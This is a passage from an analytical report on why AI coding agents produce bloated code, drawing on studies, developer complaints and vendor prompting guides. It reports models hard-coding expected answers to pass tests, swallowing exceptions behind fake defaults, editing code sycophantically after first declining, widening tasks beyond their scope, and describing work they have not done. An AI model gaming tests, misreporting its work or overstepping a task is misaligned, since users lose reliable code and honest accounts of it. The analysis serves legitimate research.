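Prompts improved the code's initial quality more than they slowed its decline. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. It cut GPT-5.5's verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages the model fully solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Quality still declined over the stages for every model given this prompt except GPT-5.4, one of the three tested. A general request for quality may not help even at the start. When Kadam tested quality instructions on four models with a single call each, an automatic code checker found more maintainability problems in every model's code. Zhu and colleagues' clause may have worked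 better because it asked for something specific.

### Requests to keep refactoring

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people ask an agent to improve code that hardly needs it. The study used 60 Java programs, of which 50 were short textbook algorithms and 10 were highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the code (restructure it without changing what it does), but never said what to change or why. The study tested five models through Codex and Claude Code.

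Only 454 of the 3,000 turns left the code unchanged. On the short algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first made no edits after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until the tenth turn or close to it. Before first stopping, the models changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program contained, counting added, deleted and modified lines. GPT-5.4, which never stopped, had the highest total, about three times the original length per turn. On the larger student projects, the totals were 0.5 to 0.9 times the original length.

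Some of that editing was worthwhile, since complexity and the number of detected code problems fell sharply after the first turn. Both then levelled off, while the links between classes kept increasing. The later turns mostly added structure. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 added 42 classes, methods and similar elements per program and deleted about 7.

When the user persisted, agents also edited code they had at first declined to change. On the algorithm programs, Opus 4.8 first declined, then changed an amount of code nearly seven times the programs' original length. On the student projects, it edited the code in 72% of the turns in which it also seemed to say that no change was needed. The 72% figure is less reliable because a keyword search identified those statements. Across the experiment, the search flagged about 600 turns, and the agent edited code in about 170 of them. All of these count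 as contradictions, but an agent might have edited one method and said that the rest was already clean.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user even when that is unhelpful. They trace sycophancy to training on human preferences, which rewards answers that raters approve of. If they are right, preference training can cause code bloat even when raters don't favour longer code, because an agent rewarded for doing what people ask learns to do so even when the best answer is to leave the code alone.

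The explanation is plausible but untested, since the study didn't include a version of any model without preference training. The best evidence for it is that the agent resumed editing after declining, when the code hadn't changed and only the user's insistence was new. A single coding task scored by tests has no insistent user. But training on tests alone can also make a model reluctant to leave code unchanged, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. And a user who asks for refactoring ten times may want more of it, in which case continuing is ordinary instruction-following. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated user as a worst case.

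Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by sending the same ten requests to an open model before training, after preference training and after training on tests alone. If sycophancy is the cause, preference training should make the model more likely to give in after declining a request. Training on tests alone should mostly make it less likely to decline initially.

Compliance can also reduce bloat. Nearly all the models that Zhu and colleagues tested made smaller edits when the user asked them to keep the original code. If preference training makes models more compliant, its effect on how much code they write will depend partly on what users ask for.

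## What developers report and what vendors say they changed

Developers see models write extra code in their own projects as well as on benchmarks, and often guess at the cause. Vendors know how they trained their models but rarely attribute a habit to the rewards they used. When vendors respond to complaints about extra code, they may change the model's training, change the system prompt (the instructions that a product sends with every request), or advise users to word their requests differently. Only a change in training can involve rewards. Anthropic's responses are the easiest to follow over time because it publishes a prompting guide for most new Claude models.

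### Extra effort and fear of errors in 2025

Anthropic said it had trained Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, and that customers who liked the earlier models' "above and beyond" behaviour might now have to ask for it. It advised customers moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to expand requests like "Create an analytics dashboard" by asking for as many relevant features as possible.

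That change in training could plausibly reduce bloat, but following instructions precisely limits the amount of code only if the instructions set a limit. A request for a dashboard doesn't specify how many charts to draw or whether to add an export button.

In the same guide, Anthropic warned that frontier models sometimes concentrate on making tests pass at the expense of a general solution, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. A hard-coded answer is usually shorter than a real solution, so this failure produces too little code. Anthropic's remedy could lead to too much code, because its sample prompt asks for a solution that is "robust, maintainable, and extendable", and a model might respond by adding more checks and abstractions.

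OpenAI described a different training target that year, saying it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent at launch, to match human style and people's preferences about pull requests. People have to read pull requests before accepting them, so these preferences may well favour small patches, as the reviewers in Zhu and colleagues' study did. If so, the effect didn't obviously last. GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model with the same family name, had an edit precision of only 40% on planted bugs, though OpenAI may have changed the training in between.

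In the best-known complaint of 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote on X on 9 October that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". An exception is an error that stops a program unless some code catches it. Karpathy (2025) said he didn't know what the labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, and jokingly asked for better rewards when exceptions occur. He attached a function that takes absurd precautions before dividing two numbers. The function was satire written on request, so it illustrates the complaint but isn't evidence for it.

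Other replies described real work. A user called CoinAnole had seen recent models from all the major developers catch unexpected values and substitute fake ones so that a function could never fail. CoinAnole had to tell the models that errors were acceptable. Tom Dörr recommended limiting how much Claude could write at each step, which in his experience made the code much more concise. Some people who agree that models write a lot of error handling want it. A developer named Jonas said that earlier models had given him a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions", meaning errors that the code catches and then ignores, but he liked the defensive code that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

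*Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* spells out how RL could produce the habit. Training penalizes code that crashes or fails unit tests, so models learn to catch the error and return a made-up default. Here is an invented function of that kind:

```python
def unread_count(db, user):
    try:
        return db.count_unread(user)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the database query is broken, a test that only checks whether the home page loads will pass with the `try` block and fail without it. A test that stores three unread messages and checks that the count is 3 will fail either way. The fallback therefore earns extra reward only where tests are shallow. How often that happens depends on the mix of tests in a company's training tasks, which outsiders can't see.

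Other causes could produce the same function. A judge who reads code without running it may take error handling as a sign of care, and models also learn from a lot of public production code, where such checks are common. Karpathy's complaint shows that an experienced developer found the checks excessive, but it doesn't show why models write them.

### Opus 4.5 and the thousand lines

Anthropic later acknowledged the problem in its own models. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's general guide, it describes Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as having "a tendency to overengineer", with extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. The guide's answer is a sample prompt that users can add, which covers:

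- scope, where a bug fix shouldn't include cleaning up the surrounding code;
- documentation, where the model shouldn't add comments or type annotations to code it didn't change;
- defensive coding, where it should check user input and outside services but trust the program's own code;
- abstraction, where it shouldn't write a helper for something that happens once, or design for needs that may never arise.

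This is advice to users, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much the prompt helps. The guide also suggests a cause unrelated to rewards. Anthropic found these two models more responsive to system prompts than their predecessors, so emphatic instructions written for older models could make them overdo things. The guide recommends toning down prompts that urged earlier models to be thorough. Some over-engineering in early 2026 may therefore have come from using old prompts with more responsive models.

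The warning fits the results on code that agents extend over several requests, where Opus 4.6 accumulated a lot of clutter. It seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' measurements, in which the same model made some of the smallest repairs of any model, but repairing a planted bug leaves much less room for extra files or a flexible design than building a feature does.

Karpathy's second account came in January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model. By then he was doing most of his coding through a few Claude Code sessions. A commenter quoted his notes in a Hacker News thread opened by bigwheels (2026). Karpathy wrote that models overcomplicate code, inflate abstractions and leave dead code behind. They would write "an inefficient, bloated, brittle construction over 1000 lines of code", then immediately cut it to 100 lines when he asked whether they could do something simpler.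 They also sometimes changed or removed comments and code unrelated to the task. A few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads for standing guidance, hadn't fixed any of this. He still considered the tools a huge net improvement.

The cut from 1,000 lines to 100 suggests that the model could write the short version but didn't do so by default. This evidence is limited because Karpathy's question contained an idea. If he proposed the simpler design, the model had information on its second attempt that it lacked on its first. He also doesn't report running the same tests on both versions, so the short one may have dropped checks that the long one needed. The model's quick agreement fits his complaint that models are too sycophantic and don't push back when they should, and a model that agrees this readily might cut necessary code.

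Either kind of reward could produce this behaviour. A test-based reward wouldn't discourage the long version. A preference reward might score it higher because it looks more complete, then score agreement higher once the user objects. Karpathy's account isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and he doesn't claim that it is.

Other developers in the thread were more satisfied. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, described code that an agent wrote while he gave it instructions from his phone on a train. He had checked the code closely enough to rule out architectural mistakes, and said he would have been happy to write it himself. The commenter shawabawa3 found agent-written code better than before, partly because agents did refactoring that people never got around to. Macha, who had only recently found agents worth using, would describe the architecture,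 let the agent write the code, then send back written instructions for cleaning it up.

Macha also described a newer problem, in which colleagues gave a stakeholder's requirements straight to Claude or Cursor and shipped the result once it passed the existing tests, without understanding it well. They were judging the code by the same standard as a test-based reward. If users don't read the code, they won't object to its size, and a company that trains on their reactions would get no signal to shorten it.

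### A shorter system prompt for Claude 5

Anthropic issued new guidance about extra work for the first Claude 5 models, released in mid-2026. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* links the problem to effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. At higher effort, the model can gather more context and deliberate longer than routine work needs, so the guide offers a prompt against "unrequested tidying or refactoring". The prompt repeats most of the advice for Opus 4.5 and adds that the model shouldn't use compatibility code to keep an old interface working when it could simply change the code that uses it.

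If Anthropic is right, more thinking can lead to more unneeded edits in at least one model. Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly reduced them in most models. Both may be true if the effect depends on how much code the model is working with. A model fixing a ten-line function mostly uses extra thinking to find the bug, but in a large repository it may also notice other code to tidy. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't report how much the number of edits rises with effort.

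Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Opus 5* that the model can go beyond the scope of a task by adding steps nobody requested or applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Its replies and the documents it writes also tend to be longer than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the effort setting reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply, so Anthropic recommends asking for brevity separately. This agrees with evidence from training experiments that reasoning and output can change length independently.

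Anthropic then removed many of its own restrictions. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reported that the company had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The old prompt included instructions to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. The new one includes an instruction to match the surrounding code in comments, naming and idiom.

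Shihipar gives two reasons for the change. The first is that older models often wrote incorrect comments, which justified a blanket rule despite its drawbacks, while newer models can use their own judgement. The second is that the rules had begun to conflict. Anthropic read transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found single requests with instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments, because the instructions came from the system prompt, the project's files and the user.

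The post helps explain earlier complaints because Claude Code had been instructing Claude to hold back, at least on comments. Without those instructions, the model would probably have written more comments than users saw, and developers using it through another tool may have had a different experience. So a habit seen in one product doesn't directly show the effect of training.

The post is weaker evidence that bloat has declined. Shihipar doesn't describe the coding evaluations, and if they only measure whether the code works, they wouldn't detect longer patches. The new comment rule can also produce more text than the old one. In a project where every function has a ten-line description, a model that matches the surrounding code would write another ten lines for a new function. That might annoy some users, but it would be consistent with what the project's maintainers do.

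In his notes on a talk with the Claude Code team that month, Willison wrote that lists of things not to do can lower the quality of the latest models' results. The sample prompt for Fable 5 is largely such a list, with four sentences that begin with "Don't". Developers could reasonably start without the prompt and add it only if the extra code appears. Anthropic similarly recommends that Fable 5 users consider removing older instructions if the default performance is better. With restrictive prompts in Orlanski and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote less verbose code but fully solved fewer stages.

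Earlier in July, Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) had put some of the responsibility on requests. It explains that when a request leaves something open, the model has to act on its best guess of what the user wants, and longer jobs contain more of these gaps. On this account, an unwanted abstraction may be a wrong guess about the project's future, which better instructions would prevent without any change to the reward. But this doesn't explain why the wrong guesses so often add code instead of leaving it out. Training is an obvious possible cause.

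### Accounts from later in 2026

The complaints continued after these releases. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, written around June 2026 and updated into September, Dan Luu refers to the "giant, overly complex, pile of code the agents produce". Luu runs agents at a scale where nobody can read everything they write, and expects anything that tests don't constrain to get worse. Luu's answer is much heavier randomized testing, which keeps generating new inputs instead of reusing a fixed list. These tests check the code's behavior, so a program can pass them and still be much longer than necessary.

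Luu also quotes Em Chu, a compiler engineer, who describes the tests that models write as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review" but poor at finding bugs. If Chu is right, some agents add test code that serves to reassure a reader, as one would expect from a reward based on people's approval. But in the planted-bug measurements, agents' tests caught more bugs than the existing tests in the same files, which suggests that agents' tests are generally better than Chu describes. Compilers may be an unusually demanding case.

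Luu found that agents had become much better at following written instructions. They used to contradict AGENTS.md, an instruction file like CLAUDE.md, roughly once every few days of agent work. After Luu added a note telling them to reread the instructions whenever the tool compressed a long session into a summary, the rate fell to about once every 100 days of agent work. The note later no longer seemed necessary, and Luu says it may have been a placebo.

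That experience may also explain why Karpathy couldn't fix the problem through CLAUDE.md, since his instructions may have dropped out of the session partway through. Developers who see a model ignore a request for simple code might conclude that training has made the habit too strong, even if the tool had dropped the request. Better handling of long sessions could also make models look more restrained without any change in their training.

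Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5.1, a model from later in 2026, deals most directly with patch size. In Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the company reports that on open-ended features the model delivers what the user asked for "and sometimes more". It may fix nearby code, extend behaviour that the task didn't mention, or commit more test files than the change warrants. Anthropic also lists whole-file rewrites for small changes among the problems users may notice. (Rewriting a file doesn't necessarily enlarge the patch, because a version-control system counts only the lines that end up different.)

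Under the recommended instruction, the model should report unrelated bugs instead of fixing them. It may use any temporary scripts to check its work, but should add at most about one permanent test for each requested behaviour. Anthropic says this greatly reduces both unrequested changes and the test code that the model commits, without measurably affecting how often it completes the task. Unlike the advice for Opus 4.5, this claim refers to a measurement of unneeded code itself, but Anthropic doesn't publish the size of the drop or describe the tasks. The direction of the effect agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that asking a model to preserve the original code reduces editing.

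Under the instruction, a model given an ambiguous task should choose the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support, state its assumption, and not "build for the other readings as well". Presumably Anthropic had seen Fable 5.1 build for several readings at once. Hidden tests would encourage this. Suppose a task has two equally likely readings and the tests check only one of them. A model that implements one reading passes half the time. If the readings are compatible, a model that implements both passes every time and gets twice the reward on average, but it also writes code for a reading that wasn't intended.

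This behaviour fits the idea that models write extra code in case unknown tests require it better than most of what developers report does. But a judge might also reward a reply that covers both readings, and a cautious employee who couldn't ask the client might cover both too. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model hedges less after training on tasks whose instructions specify everything the tests check.

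Anthropic also has to prevent the opposite failure, in which the model does too little. Its guide for Fable 5.1 contains a longer prompt for cases where the model stops early, describes work that it hasn't done, or asks permission for something the user already requested. In that prompt, Anthropic tells the model neither to narrow nor to widen the task. Reward designers face the same difficulty, since a reward that penalizes large edits can teach a model to leave the code unchanged.

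The guidance for the newest models is again specific to each. Anthropic's general guide covers models up to Fable 5.2 but warns about over-engineering only in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and it tells readers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model. Later models may still over-engineer. The separate guides include topics such as "code ownership" for Fable 5.2 and "initiative and scope" for Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic evidently still expects users to have to manage how much a model takes on.

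### Training, prompts and advice compared

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5.5 also advises developers to be explicit with coding agents about code reuse, expected tests, and acceptance criteria. Asking for reuse addresses duplication, one of the main forms of clutter in code that agents extend repeatedly. The guidance suggests starting with a low verbosity setting for concise replies, but that setting concerns the text of a response and won't necessarily make the patch smaller.

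Several vendors have published more about training in technical papers than in their user guides. Here are their statements beside the ones above:

| Kind of response | Vendor or model | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic, Claude 4 | More precise instruction-following |
| Training | OpenAI, codex-1 | Human style and pull-request preferences |
| Training | Cursor, Composer 2 | Extra rewards for coding style |
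| Training | Qwen team | Learning from users' reactions to an assistant |
| Training | *AiXapply* | A reward that penalizes unrequested changes |
| System prompt | Anthropic, Claude 5 | Over 80% of Claude Code's prompt removed |
| Advice | Anthropic, Opus 4.5 onwards | Sample prompts against extra code and scope |
| Advice | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Explicit requests about reuse, tests and acceptance |

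Only *AiXapply* describes a reward that directly targets unneeded changes, and its model does one narrow job. Cursor's style rewards could favour concise code, but "style" could equally mean consistent names or useful comments. The Qwen team's overaction scores improved slightly, though they were generated by a language model. Advice to users has the best independent support, because Zhu and colleagues tested a preservation clause on many models and published the figures.

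Advice on prompting makes up a large share of vendors' responses, but this is weak evidence of what causes bloated code, because a vendor can add a sentence to a guide in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer and may make it worse at something else. If a prompt removes most of the extra code, the model is able to write without it, but the prompt would work whether the habit came from test-based rewards, preference-based rewards or imitation of public code.

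### Inferring a reward from a symptom

Developers' accounts are good evidence that models write unneeded code, because many people describe the same few habits and the vendors confirm them. They are much worse evidence that one model writes more of it than another. Luu demonstrates why with "caveman mode", a popular prompt that makes an agent communicate in terse fragments. On one task that involved speeding up a program, the average costs were:

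| Runs of each version | Terse mode | Ordinary mode | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | $23.10 | 48% |
| 2 | $12.45 | $40.38 | 69% |
| 50 | $17.97 | $24.21 | 26% |

The saving measured over the first two runs was more than twice the average over 50 runs. On two other tasks, the agent's results were probably worse in terse mode.

The quality of the result also varied between runs. The speed-up on that first task had a standard deviation of 0.075 with GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, while the average speed-ups of the best and worst GPT configurations that Luu tested differed by only 0.069. If both configurations had that standard deviation and their results were normally distributed, the worse one would beat the better one in about 26% of single-run comparisons. These figures concern speed and cost, but code length probably varies between runs as well, so a developer who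 tries a new model twice and finds that it writes less code may be seeing chance variation.

Linking a symptom to a particular reward is harder still. Luu reports hearing from others that models' abilities come from the RL environments people build for them, and wonders whether a shortage of good environments explains why models write poor tests. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, made a more careful argument of the same kind. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) reported on 4 July that newer Claude models sometimes misused the editing tool in Pi, an independent coding agent. The tool accepts a list of edits, each containing the old text and the new text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 would get both texts right but add an invented third field, such as "requireUnique" or "oldText2", so Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models didn't do this.

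His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Claude Code's own editing tool takes an old text, a new text and one optional setting.
2. Claude Code is forgiving. It accepts alternative names, repairs some errors and silently discards fields it doesn't recognize.
3. Anthropic probably trains newer models with RL inside Claude Code or something very like it.
4. In that environment, a call with an invented field still completes the task and earns the reward, so training barely discourages it.
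5. The model learns to expect an optional third field. In Pi's tool that field has no name, so the model makes one up.

The last step explains why the invented names kept changing. Ronacher compared older and newer models with the same tool, and examined Claude Code's program to see which errors it tolerates. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the session halved that rate, and a strict mode that blocks unknown fields eliminated the failures.

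The strict mode would have worked whatever the cause, so it doesn't support the theory about training. The failures also didn't appear in a fresh, single request, so the contents of a session matter too. Ronacher calls the theory his strongest hypothesis and acknowledges that outsiders can't know what Anthropic does in its RL environments. The theory prompted Willison (2026) to ask, in a short commentary called *Better Models*, whether independent tools should offer several editing formats and use whichever suits the model. He noted that OpenAI has talked about training its models to use a different format, apply_patch.

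The edits in Ronacher's cases were correct, so his findings concern the form of a tool call, not the size of a patch. But his argument has the same structure as the case against test-based rewards. In both, a defect survives because the training environment doesn't penalize it. Something must also produce the defect, and Ronacher suggests the optional setting of Claude Code's tool as a possible cause. A plain test reward clearly doesn't penalize extra lines of code, but developers can't tell from outside whether those lines come from hedging against hidden tests, a judge's preferences, or habits the model had before this training began.
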